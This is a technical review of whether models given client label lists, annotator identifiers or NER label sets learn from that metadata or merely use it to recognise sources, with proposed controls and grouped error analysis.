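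Identity lookup would produce this pattern, because the model has learned nothing specific to a new client. But a model that reads each list as a set of options could also lose some of its gain. The new lists may combine intents in ways the model never saw in training, or most of the wrong answers on new clients may be intents on the list, so ruling out unlisted intents wouldn't prevent them. The remaining gain is ambiguous too, because the model may be treating a new client like the known client with the most similar list.

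Another problem is that averaging over coverage levels mixes the effect of new clients with the effect of changed lists. On known clients, the model without noise gained between 2.2 and 2.9 points at four coverage levels and lost 1.9 points at the fifth, 100%. The paper doesn't break down the results for new clients by coverage level. A gain of 1.3 points at four levels and a loss of 3.2 at the other would also average 0.4.

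On known clients, noise improved the result at 100% coverage by 2.5 points, which adds 0.5 points to an average over five coverage levels. The two models also differ by 0.5 points on new clients, so the noise may have helped the model cope with overlong lists without improving how it handles unfamiliar clients.

### Why the text-only model fell too

The text-only model scores 18.3 points lower on new clients than on known ones, a far larger difference than any gain from the lists. It can't have memorised the lists, because it never receives them. The lists do affect its score through the filter, but on known clients the shortest lists lowered its score by only 4.8 points. The filter could therefore explain most of the fall only if the new clients' lists were much worse. The training set was also about 9% smaller than before, which is probably too little to matter much.

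One possible cause is that tickets contain traces of the client, such as product names or the wording of a contact form. A text-only model can learn to recognise clients from these traces and predict their usual intents, which doesn't work for new clients. In that case, the gain from the list on known clients understates the total amount of lookup, because the text-only model already does some of it.

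The new clients may also have a different mix of intents, file similar messages under different intents, or have tickets that are harder to classify. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on new hospitals, cameras, users and other sources, explains that comparing scores on known and new sources can't show which explanation is right, because the two scores come from different test data. If wheat grows more densely in North America than in Europe, a model trained on European photographs will count North American wheat badly, but a model trained on North American photographs might too.

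*WILDS* addresses this by training a second model on a mixture that includes some data from the new sources, then testing both models on the same remaining data. For wheat, the second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so unfamiliarity lowered the first model's score by about 14 points. Narotamo and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so we don't know how much of the 18 points is due to unfamiliarity.

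Differences between clients could explain much of the result. On a *WILDS* dataset of product reviews, a model that predicts star ratings averaged 71.9% accuracy, but 53.8% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. The accuracy of Zendesk's text-only model ranged from 60.1% on e-commerce tickets to 72.4% on software tickets, all from known clients.

A fall of 18 points is also large for a model trained on hundreds of clients. Saeb and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from the phone sensors of up to 30 people. On a random split, the error was about 2% regardless of the number of people. On people held out of training, it was 27% with data from only two people and 7% to 9% with data from 30. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) reports that a neural network on the same dataset had an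 F1 score of 0.967 on a random split and 0.935 on held-out people. Businesses vary more than the ways people walk, but these results give some reason to suspect that Zendesk's held-out clients were unusual.

At least one of the clients the model had never seen was probably very large. In the main experiment, four finance clients supplied 15,044 test tickets, nearly a quarter of the validation set from which the test tickets came. Because that split was random, those four clients must have supplied roughly a quarter of the whole dataset, or some 25,000 tickets each. The other clients averaged about 500. Filling a test set with 10.6% of the tickets would take around 90 ordinary clients or two of the large ones, and this test set came from only "a few clients".

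Holding out a client of that size also removes a lot of one kind of training data. If a bank supplied most of the examples of disputed card payments, every model would be bad at recognising them without the bank's data, whether or not it had relied on client identity. Little and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with holding out patients.

### Thousands of tickets, a few clients

Both gains on new clients passed the researchers' significance test, with p-values of at most 0.001. But their t-test treats 1,000 overlapping random subsets of the test tickets as separate experiments, so drawing four times as many subsets would double the t-values without adding any tickets. Suppose that the models with and without lists differ in correctness on 10% of about 45,000 tickets, and that each subset contains half of the tickets. The gain would then vary between subsets with a standard deviation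 of about 0.15 points. The t-test divides this by the square root of 1,000, so a gain of 0.4 points would give a t-value of about 85, and even a gain of 0.02 points would pass easily.

Two random halves of the same pool share half of their members on average. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) reports that a search for subsets with little overlap among 1,000 such halves of a programming benchmark yielded only three.

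Zendesk wants to know whether lists will help the next client, which a test on individual tickets would not measure even if it were done correctly. All of a client's tickets share one list, so a misleading list may cause errors on thousands of tickets at once.

Suppose there are five held-out clients with 9,000 tickets each, and the list changes accuracy by +4, +3, −1, −2 and −2 points, an average gain of 0.4 points. If the tickets were independent, with the same 10% disagreement as above, the standard error would be 0.15 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.1 to 0.7, which would suggest a small but real improvement. But the list lowered accuracy for three of the five clients. The standard error computed from the five clients' gains is 1.3 points, and the interval runs from −3.2 to +4.0. Ten times as many tickets from the same clients would narrow the first interval to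 about 0.3 to 0.5 and leave the second almost unchanged.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this situation, originally for language-model tests in which several questions concern the same passage. Let $d_{i,c}$ be 1 if only the model with the list is right on ticket $i$ of client $c$, −1 if only the text-only model is right, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ tickets and an average difference $\bar d$, the standard error of the gain is

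$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c} - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each client, then squares each sum. A client whose tickets all shift in the same direction therefore contributes much more than one whose deviations cancel out. In the example, the formula gives 1.15 points, nearly eight times the figure for independent tickets. On real language-model tests, Miller found ratios from 1.1 to 3.

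Those tests had hundreds of passages, and the formula needs many groups to be reliable. This is why it gives 1.15 in the example, while the more careful calculation gives 1.3. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals can fail on small grouped tests. Resampling whole groups is a common alternative, but Zendesk's clients are very unequal, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that even a bootstrap designed for grouped data gets worse as the groups become fewer and more unequal.

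With very few clients, no method can produce strong evidence. If lists made no difference on average and each client's gain were equally likely to be positive or negative, five clients would all have gains of the same sign one time in sixteen, a p-value of 0.06. Even if every client gained, this test would need at least eleven clients to reach the researchers' threshold of 0.001. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) makes the same point about medicine, where ten thousand images from three hospitals amount to three experiments on whether a model works at a new hospital.

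Narotamo and colleagues also split the clients only once. They averaged each score over four training runs, but all four presumably used the same training and held-out clients. Nadeau and Bengio noted in *Inference for the Generalization Error* that most significance tests in machine learning ignore the variation that comes from the choice of training set. Here, that choice determines which clients the model can learn from, and perhaps whether they include a large bank.

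### Where the new clients' lists came from

As in the main experiment, the researchers built the clients' lists from a production model's past predictions, so the lists may contain hints about particular test tickets. This matters more for small clients. For a client with 50 tickets, a list with 98% coverage can leave out only one ticket's intent, so it includes nearly every intent the production model predicted. For a client with 10,000 tickets, the list can leave out intents that account for 200 tickets, and a single ticket seldom determines whether an intent is listed. The leak was therefore small if the held-out clients were large. The filter also uses the list for all three models, so a leak through the filter should largely cancel out of the gain.

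A more serious concern is that these clients were new to the classifier but not to Zendesk. The production model had already processed their tickets and may have trained on some of them. Its predictions summarise what each client's customers usually ask about, but a business that has just signed up has no such history. A list the business writes itself might be less accurate, which might make the gain smaller than 0.4 points. The researchers could check this by asking the held-out clients to write their own lists, or by building the lists only from tickets older than any in the test, using a production model that had never trained on those clients.

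### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to measure how much lookup alone can achieve is to replace each client's list with a code that identifies the client but carries no other information about it. A random string of 683 digits would work, but another client's real list, assigned at random before training and then kept, would be better. This preserves the lists' lengths and overlaps, so the codes are as easy to tell apart as the real lists. The filter would still use each client's true list.

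If these codes helped the model on known clients as much as real lists do, lookup could explain all of the real lists' benefit on those clients, although the model might still use real lists differently. If the codes barely helped, the benefit of real lists would have to come from their contents.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used a control of this kind on models that predict whether each of 5,002 people would judge a comment toxic. One model had a separate layer for each person and extra layers for groups such as men and women or people of similar age. In the control, they shuffled people between the groups and retrained the model. The F1 score for men was 67.7 with the true groups and 67.6 with the shuffled ones, and the difference was not statistically significant for any group. This shows that group membership added nothing detectable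 to what the model had learned about each person.

Another control swaps lists between clients at test time, without retraining. The main difficulty is that a random swap may give a shoe shop a bank's list, which would cause errors even in a model that uses lists properly. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this effect in a language model that sorts news articles into categories with the help of six earlier articles by the same user. Giving the model a random other user's articles lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, although the user's own articles had raised it by only 2.3 points compared with a model trained without earlier articles. Much of the loss came from the change of topic, since the swap still lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when the model received only the categories of the six articles.

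They therefore also swapped histories between users with similar articles, and compared users from the training set with users held out of it.

| Replacement for the user's own history | Loss, known users | Loss, new users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 11.0 points (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 points (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 points (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 points (−1.1 to 2.2) |

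The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. A swap can stop the model from recognizing a user only if the model has seen that user before. In both rows, the loss is about three points larger for known users than for new ones, as recognition would produce, but the intervals are too wide to establish it. Zendesk could run the same comparison with lists from similar businesses. A larger loss on known clients than on new ones would be evidence of lookup, but the loss on known clients alone would be weak evidence. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about recommendation systems, where a feature of the model's design inflated the effect of shuffling users.

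Romanova and colleagues also ran a test similar to the code control, training models in which each user permanently received one similar user's history. These models reached 78.9% accuracy, against 79.4% with the users' own histories, but fell to 76.1% when given the users' own histories at test time. The models may have used the borrowed history to identify the user, but because the donors were similar, its content may also have been useful. Using histories from random users would have made the result easier to interpret.

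A third option is to give a known client a new list that is still correct. The tickets stay the same, so differences in difficulty between clients cannot affect the result. If the model uses the content of the list, accuracy should stay about the same. If it uses the list to identify the client, the gain should fall towards its level for new clients. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, make such replacements one record at a time, exchanging each record in a user's history for another user's record of similar subject, relevance and length.

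It is hard to disguise a client's label list while keeping it accurate. The typical list has 123 intents at 98% coverage and 91 at 96%, so about 32 intents account for only 2% of the tickets. Zendesk could replace those 32 with rare intents from similar businesses without making the list wrong for many tickets. But the remaining 91 could easily be enough to identify the client, so a small drop in the gain would not rule out lookup, though a large drop would be evidence that the model had relied on an exact match.

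The most informative experiment would repeat the held-out test so that every client is held out once. The researchers could divide the clients into ten groups and hold out each group in turn. They would then repeat the training with half of each held-out client's tickets added back, as in the mixed comparison from *WILDS*, and test on the other half both times. This would measure the gain from each client's list on the same tickets, once when the client is new to the model and once when it is known. The difference between the two gains would show how much of the list's benefit depends on having trained on that client, regardless of how difficult its tickets are.

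The analysis would then treat each client as one observation. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting both an average over all records and an average that weights every group equally. In Zendesk's data, one finance client has as many tickets as fifty ordinary clients, so the average over records mostly describes the largest customers, while the equally weighted average describes a typical one. Baygin and colleagues also warn that repeated splits don't create new groups, so the uncertainty still depends on the number of clients.

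*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) describes a way to check estimates of how well a model will perform on new sources. The method sets one source aside, makes the estimate from the remaining data, and compares it with the actual score on the source it set aside. Over many sources, the average error shows any bias in the estimates, and the spread of the errors shows how far off an estimate may be for a single new source.

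Gains measured for individual clients can be misleading when those clients have few tickets. Romanova and colleagues had about five test articles per user, and a tenth of the users seemed to account for half of the total effect of swapping histories. When they simulated data in which every user had the same underlying effect, the measured effect looked almost as concentrated.

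## Annotator identifiers: language models that predict how a person will rate a text

Whether an email is polite or a comment offensive depends partly on who is reading it. Some researchers therefore train models to predict how a particular person will rate a text, using both the text and information about that person. The clients in this case are annotators, the people whose ratings make up the training data. A dataset often has hundreds of annotators, so researchers can hold out dozens at a time, whereas Zendesk's test held out only a few clients.

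Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on five tasks in *Beyond Demographics*. Their data contain 147,648 ratings (147,297 in the preprint) of 21,632 texts by 2,614 annotators in the United States. In the table, a profile is a combination of race, age group, gender and education.

| Task | Texts | Annotators | Held out for testing | Annotators who share the most common profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
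| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 53 | 16 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 53 | 17 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 102 | 24 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 297 | 86 |

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of input. One was the text alone. The other three began with a line giving the annotator's four attributes ("hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree"), an identifier ("unique identifier 72"), or both. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds. They scored the models by F1, averaged over the possible ratings with equal weight, so a model that always predicts the most common rating does badly.

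### Known and new annotators

In the random split, the model was tested on new texts rated by annotators who also appeared in the training data. Attributes raised the score a little on all five tasks, and identifiers raised it much more. Adding attributes to the identifier made no substantial difference, so the identifier alone could provide whatever the model had gained from the attributes.

In the held-out-client split, models given attributes, identifiers or both scored about the same as the model given only the text. An identifier that was absent from training can't help, but attributes could have. A new annotator may be a white woman in her fifties with a college degree, and the training data contain other people like her. If the model had learned how such people tend to rate texts, it should have done better with her attributes than without them.

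Orlikowski and colleagues plot these scores but don't tabulate them. The averages lie roughly between 0.2 and 0.5 on both splits, so even the best models often get a person's rating wrong. The 95% intervals cover variation between training runs but not the choice of people to hold out, and the safety result comes from only 25 people. But the results are consistent across the five tasks, which together have 530 held-out annotators.

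The two splits also differ in that most texts in the held-out-client test appear in the training data with other people's ratings. The model can therefore learn roughly how people rate a given text, and only has to predict how the new person will differ. This makes it risky to compare scores between the splits, but comparing scores with and without metadata within each split is still fair.

Llama 3 also had little useful knowledge of this kind before fine-tuning. Describing the annotator to the chat version of the model made no difference or slightly lowered scores on most tasks, but it raised the politeness score by about 3 points.

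### How four attributes identify a person

Attributes may help with known annotators and not with new ones because a combination of attributes can identify a person. Suppose a task has 262 annotators, 125 of whom are men. Twenty-five of those men are in their fifties, two of the 25 are Asian, and one of the two has a graduate degree. None of these attributes is unusual, but together they identify him. The real offensiveness data contain exactly one man with this profile. The categories allow more than a thousand combinations, so a few hundred annotators will include many with unique profiles, much as a long list of labels can identify a business.

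In the random split, the model trains on about 35 offensiveness ratings from each annotator. It can learn one man's rating habits and associate them with the words "asian, 50 to 59 years old, a man, a graduate degree". This works well when the test set contains more of his ratings, but badly for another man with the same profile, because the model will treat one person's taste as the taste of a group.

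Orlikowski and colleagues checked for this by comparing two sets of annotators within the random split. One set had profiles that nobody else shared, and the other had the most common profiles (the top five for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, the top three for safety, and the top one for sentiment). Attributes improved predictions most for annotators with unique profiles, and gave no consistent or substantial improvement for those with common ones.

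If the model had learned how groups rate texts, people with common profiles should have been easier to predict. The 86 people with the most common sentiment profile supply about 2,500 training ratings, while a person with a unique profile supplies about 29. The extra data didn't help, which suggests that these 86 people had little in common for the model to learn.

A simple calculation shows how lookup leads to this pattern. Suppose each person's ratings deviate from the average by $g + u$, where $g$ is the same for everyone with that profile and $u$ is the person's own tendency. Let these have variances $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$. If $n$ training annotators share a profile and the model learns their average deviation exactly, knowing the profile reduces the mean squared error by

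$$\sigma_g^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} \ \text{(known annotators)}, \qquad \sigma_g^2 - \frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} \ \text{(a new person with the same profile)}.$$

The term $\sigma_u^2/n$ is the effect of memorising individuals, which reduces the error for known annotators and increases it by the same amount for new ones. Suppose $\sigma_g^2 = 5$ and $\sigma_u^2 = 25$. For a known annotator, the profile reduces the error by 30 if it is unique and by about 6.6 if sixteen people share it. For a new person, it increases the error by 20 if only one training annotator had that profile, and reduces it by about 3.4 if sixteen did. A sensibly trained model would give less weight to rare profiles, so the actual increase should be smaller. But the formula shows how attributes can seem useful on a random split even when $\sigma_g^2$ is zero.

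In an appendix, Orlikowski and colleagues discuss the rival explanation that people with rare profiles may have had unusual experiences that shape how they rate texts. The held-out test couldn't detect this, since a profile that occurs only once can't be in both the training and the test set. The researchers think lookup is more likely because actual identifiers improve predictions so much.

The code control proposed for Zendesk would help decide between the two explanations. If predictions for annotators with unique profiles improved just as much with randomly assigned profiles, the meaning of the attributes could not explain the improvement.

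### Personalisation as a legitimate use

An identifier is a sensible input if the model will keep serving the same people. For example, a forum might use a regular user's past ratings to hide comments she would find offensive.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that identifiers were most useful where people disagreed. They divided the texts in the random split at the median level of disagreement, then measured how far the predicted distribution of ratings for each text was from the real one. The model with identifiers came closest to the real distribution on texts with more disagreement. On every task except offensiveness, it did almost as well on these texts as on the others.

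Part of this improvement is probably automatic. A text-only model gives the same prediction for every annotator of a text, so if the predicted distribution is a tally of individual predictions, it puts everyone on one rating and can't match annotators who disagree. Any model whose predictions vary between people has an advantage, even if it mixes up who gave which rating. The higher F1 scores are therefore essential evidence that the model with identifiers also matched ratings to the right people more often.

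Another way to supply an identifier is with an *annotator embedding*, a vector of numbers that the model learns for each annotator during training. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added these vectors to the text's representation in BERT, a much smaller language model than Llama 3. They also tried a vector that averages learned vectors for the labels the annotator gave to other texts. The table shows the metadata gain in points of accuracy on their five datasets with more than 50 annotators.

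| Task | Examples per annotator | Annotator vector: known | Annotator vector: new | Label average: known | Label average: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 60 | +0.7 | −1.0 | +1.6 | −1.4 |
| Emotions | 2,361 | +6.9 | −0.9 | +5.5 | −1.5 |
| Humour | 133 | +3.9 | −0.8 | +2.5 | −1.2 |
| Textual inference | 24 | +3.4 | −0.5 | +3.2 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment | 41 | +13.1 | −3.1 | +15.8 | −6.9 |

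Deng and colleagues describe the loss on new annotators as minimal, which is fair for every task except sentiment, but none of the gain carries over to new annotators. The gain on known annotators and the loss on new ones were both largest on the sentiment data, which Orlikowski and colleagues also used. The model had presumably come to depend on the vectors, which were uninformative for people who were not in its training data.

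### A study in which identifiers did harm

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) came to what looks like the opposite conclusion in *When the Majority is Wrong*. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to predict how offensive a person would find a comment on a scale from 0 to 4. The metadata were demographic attributes, answers to a survey about the person's experience of online content, and an identifier. The table shows the mean absolute error, so lower is better.

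| Information beside the text | Without identifier | With identifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Demographics and survey | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Identifiers made every version of the model worse, while descriptions made it clearly better. The identifiers most likely hurt because of how they entered the model. Fleisig and colleagues put them in front of the text as codes, and they suggest that a language model makes poor use of codes that aren't meaningful words. An earlier system by Gordon and colleagues, which gives each annotator a learned vector, supports this. On the same dataset, adding identifiers to demographics lowered that system's error from 0.81 to 0.61, but raised the error of Fleisig's model from 0.77 to 0.80.

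Deng and colleagues found similar results. On the sentiment data, pasting the identifier into the text lowered the accuracy of all six models they tried by 2 to 10 points, while adding both kinds of vector to the same models raised accuracy by 7 to 21 points. Llama 3 did benefit from pasted identifiers on this dataset, so a larger model can apparently learn to use them.

Unstable training may also have contributed. When Fleisig and colleagues added only the annotator's gender to the text, the error rose from 0.88 to 1.0. A model can ignore gender if it isn't informative, so a rise this large suggests that something went wrong in training. Adding the identifier raised the error by much less, 0.04.

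The reason the descriptions helped is less clear. The dataset had no identifiers, so Fleisig and colleagues made one for each distinct set of survey and demographic answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one annotator, so the full description was nearly always unique. The researchers don't describe holding out annotators, so the model may have reached its best score, 0.69, partly by using the descriptions to identify annotators it had seen in training.

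Lookup probably doesn't explain all of it, though. A model that received only the annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had an error of 0.79, as good as with the full demographics. An average of 31 annotators shared each combination of these answers, with a standard deviation of 142. This uneven distribution implies that the typical annotator shared a combination with several hundred others, far too many for it to work as an identifier. An opinion about toxic posts is also much more closely related to the task than age or education, so it may well help predict how new people will rate a comment.

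*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) found that survey answers and past ratings were enough to predict toxicity ratings well, and that demographics were only somewhat helpful. Asking a new user a few questions about the task, or for a few sample ratings, therefore seems more promising than collecting a demographic profile.

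### Demographic descriptions in 2026

Newer studies mostly confirm that demographics do little to predict an individual's ratings, but their findings about groups conflict. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement about a text comes from demographics. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of it in any of three datasets. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was 63% to 71%. This means that $\sigma_g^2$ in the formula above is small.

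Wang and colleagues then compared language models that received demographics with models that didn't. For individual ratings, the benefit was small and inconsistent. Fine-tuned models that reasoned explicitly about demographics had a balanced accuracy of 0.565, compared with 0.583 without demographics. But when they averaged the predictions for all annotators of a text, demographics lowered the mean squared error from 0.120 to 0.075. They explain that averaging cancels out individual quirks, which demographics can't predict, and leaves the small group effects visible.

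That is a sound statistical argument, but the size of the improvement may be misleading. Without demographics, a model that always picks its most likely answer gives a text the same label for every annotator, so its average for that text is either 0 or 1. If 40% of people find a comment offensive, an average of 0 has a squared error of 0.16. A model that labelled the comment "offensive" for a random 30% of them would have an error of only 0.01, without using any information about groups. Balanced accuracy, which here depends only on whether the average falls above or below a cut-off, rose only from 0.684 to 0.686 for the fine-tuned models. Shuffling the profiles between annotators would show how much of the improvement depends on matching each profile to the right person.

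The study found some evidence of real group knowledge in the models. When the models reasoned about demographics, their predictions correctly identified which groups tend to find texts more or less offensive than average. They were much weaker at predicting how a group would react to a particular text, where the best result was less than 0.04 above chance.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, avoid lookup by not training on the annotators. They gave 23 open models demographic profiles in a prompt and compared the predicted ratings with those of real groups on three of the five tasks from Orlikowski and colleagues. Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile moved the predictions towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for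 offensiveness. Averaging over all groups hid these opposite changes, so the profiles seemed to have little effect on chat models.

Adding more detail to the prompt doesn't reliably help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that additional attributes can reduce a model's agreement with human annotators. Some specialised designs do better. Wang and colleagues cite *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) as an example of gains for certain attributes or settings.

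### Which known annotators are predictable

Even for known annotators, an identifier doesn't guarantee good predictions. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, with every annotator present in the training data. The algorithms used people's past ratings and no demographics. They made larger errors for annotators who often disagreed with others, the people personalisation is meant to serve. Personalisation may still have helped these annotators, because a model without identifiers might have done even worse. The study measures only the error, not the metadata gain for each annotator, which would show whether it helped.

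Lowmanstone and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the algorithms did better on people who had supplied more ratings. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports a similar result for a task in which annotators name the unstated link between two pieces of text, such as a comparison or a cause. A model with annotator embeddings did about equally well on annotators who averaged 93 training examples and on those who averaged 540.

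How well a model predicts an annotator's labels seems to depend more on the kind of habit the annotator has than on the number of examples. Two of the annotators in the discourse study generally preferred one type of link. Two others often answered "no relation", and the model struggled to predict when they would. The researchers read these cases and found that both annotators tended to give this answer when the link was especially ambiguous or hard to interpret. A model can't predict this from an annotator's favourite label alone, because it has to judge how difficult each text is for that annotator.

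## Label lists in prompts: extraction models that memorise the list

Named entity recognition is the task of finding names and similar expressions in a text and marking each with a type. In "Marie Curie moved to Paris", a system might mark "Marie Curie" as a person and "Paris" as a location.

Researchers have published dozens of datasets for entity extraction, each with its own list of entity types, and they often train one language model on many of them at once. Here, the datasets are the clients. Each prompt contains the dataset's label list and a text, and the model writes out the entities it finds. Ideally, putting a new dataset's label list in the prompt would be enough for the model to handle that dataset.

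Every prompt from the same dataset contains the same list of labels. *Beyond Boundaries* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Taobao, a set of product titles whose prompts all contain the labels for product names and brands. A model that sees this pair of labels in thousands of prompts can use it to identify the dataset.

Recognising the dataset helps a model during training because datasets define the same label differently. In the news dataset CoNLL 2003, "location" includes countries and cities, but OntoNotes labels them "geo-political entity". Yang and colleagues trained a small model on each dataset and tested it on the other. The F1 scores for locations were 8.7 and 2.4 out of 100. A model trained on both datasets has to work out which definition applies, and the label list is an easy clue.

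### Answering without reading the labels

Suppose a training dataset consists of titles from an online shop, and one of its prompts is:

> Label set: [product name, brand]
> Text: Lumo desk lamp, white

The correct labels are brand for "Lumo" and product name for "desk lamp". If nearly all the shop's titles start with the brand, the model can learn to mark the first word as the brand and the next few words as the product name whenever this list appears, regardless of what the labels mean. Suppose a repair service then uses the model with the list [fault, product name] and the text "Desk lamp flickers after an hour". If the model treats this list like the shop's, it will mark "Desk" as a brand, although brand isn't on the list.

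Yang and colleagues report that models "mechanically memorize" the list instead of understanding the labels, but they don't measure this directly. In their example, from a dataset of Chinese addresses that was absent from training, a model trained without any of their improvements gave types that weren't on the list, apparently following patterns from other datasets about places. Those improvements included changes to the training data, so the example doesn't show that memorised lists were the cause.

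Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) give better evidence of how little a model needs the label names. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, they fine-tuned eight open language models on CoNLL 2003 after replacing its four labels with the letters A to D. The average F1 score fell by 0.17 points when the prompt explained the letters and rose by 0.01 when it didn't. They conclude that the models don't depend on entity-label links memorised before fine-tuning, which seems reasonable. But the result also means that a model trained on one fixed list can do just as well when the labels are meaningless, so a high score on a familiar dataset is no evidence that the model uses the label names.

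### Changing the list from prompt to prompt

Yang and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. With a *dynamic label set*, each training prompt lists a random selection of types in random order, but always includes the types that occur in the text. With *random label dropout*, some types disappear from both the list and the correct answer.

In the example, the model might see the lamp's title with only [brand] in the list. The correct answer is then "Lumo", and training corrects a model that also outputs "desk lamp". Label dropout changes the correct answer along with the list, so the model has to use the list to answer correctly. The random flips in Zendesk's lists, by contrast, left the correct answer unchanged, which made the list less useful.

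A model can still identify the dataset when the label list varies. If the selection comes from the dataset's own labels, a dataset with two labels allows only three different selections, and four of the 19 English training datasets have just one label. In a longer list, a single unusual label such as "coupe" can identify the dataset. The model can then apply the dataset's conventions to whichever labels are listed, but it can't ignore the list and give the dataset's usual answer.

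The dynamic label set also has a side effect. Because it always keeps the types that occur in the text, the list contains a hint about the answer. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts that contain a certain type, and let $r$ be the probability that the prompt lists the type when the text doesn't contain it. Then

$$P(\text{type occurs} \mid \text{type is listed}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,r}.$$

If $\pi = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, a listed type occurs in one in three training texts. When every prompt contains the full list, a listed type occurs in only one in five texts, so the model may find entities that aren't there. Label dropout reduces this bias because it also removes types that do occur from the list.

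*UniversalNER* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the extreme case, $r = 0$. Its model answers questions about one entity type at a time. When the training questions covered only types that occurred in the passage, the average F1 score on seven unfamiliar datasets was 31.5. Adding questions about absent types, with common types chosen more often, raised it to 53.4.

### What the varied lists contributed

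Yang and colleagues trained their model on 40 datasets in English and Chinese and tested it on 14 others. Besides varying the lists, they relabelled and pruned the training data. For the relabelling, human annotators gave types with different definitions different names, which produced a common scheme of more than 400 types. The pruning favoured variety and cut the training data from 1.4 million examples to about 52,000. The table shows F1 scores on the held-out datasets when the researchers removed one measure at a time.

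| Version | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures | 69.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 |
| Without varied lists | 68.5 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Without pruning | 66.2 | 56.6 | 61.4 |
| Without relabelling | 62.4 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| Dataset names instead of relabelling | 60.5 | 57.0 | 58.8 |
| None of the measures | 50.3 | 52.5 | 51.4 |

Varying the lists raises the score by 1.0 point, the smallest gain of the three measures. This gain is for the dynamic label set and label dropout together, so it's unclear which helped. Each score is an average over four runs, but the researchers don't report how much the runs varied, so a one-point difference is fairly weak evidence.

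The varied lists might help more when used without the other two measures. Removing the three measures separately lowers the score by 1.0, 3.7 and 4.6 points, a total of 9.3, but removing them together lowers it by 13.7. This suggests that they partly substitute for each other, which is plausible because relabelling removes the conflicts that made it useful to recognise a dataset, and pruning removes most of the repetition that made its list easy to memorise. A run with varied lists and the original data would measure how much the lists help on their own.

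The 4.6-point figure for relabelling may overstate its effect on what the model learns, because Yang and colleagues also renamed the labels in the test datasets. GPT-4, which they didn't train, lost 6.0 points when they restored the original test labels, so clearer labels at test time could account for the whole 4.6 points.

The researchers switched off the varied lists when they tested their method on datasets that were also in the training data. That choice makes sense for known clients.

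### Definitions in the prompt, and noise to make the model use them

A label's name often doesn't fully convey what a dataset means by it. *GoLLIE* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2023) therefore puts the annotation guidelines in the prompt, with a definition and a few examples for each label. But this also gives the model much more text by which to recognise a dataset, so the training includes five kinds of variation. The full model averaged an F1 score of 55.3 on datasets it wasn't trained on.

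| Measure | What it is meant to block | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Memorising the list as a fixed sequence | 55.9 |
| Drop labels from the list and the answer | Giving the usual labels regardless of the list | 54.0 |
| Paraphrase the definitions | Recognising a definition by its wording | 54.8 |
| Replace label names with LABEL_1 and so on | Relying on the name and ignoring the definition | 54.6 |
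| Show five examples out of a pool of ten | Memorising a fixed set of examples | 49.9 |

Of the first four measures, only dropping labels made a statistically significant difference (1.3 points). The model did slightly better without shuffling, though that may be chance. The last row is hard to compare with the others because this run seems to have removed the examples altogether. If so, the 5.4-point loss reflects missing information rather than a lack of variation.

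Sainz and colleagues suggest that the variation mattered little because they computed the training loss only on the answer, which limits how far the model can overfit to the guidelines. This explains it only partly, because a model that never has to reproduce a prompt can still use it to recognise the dataset.

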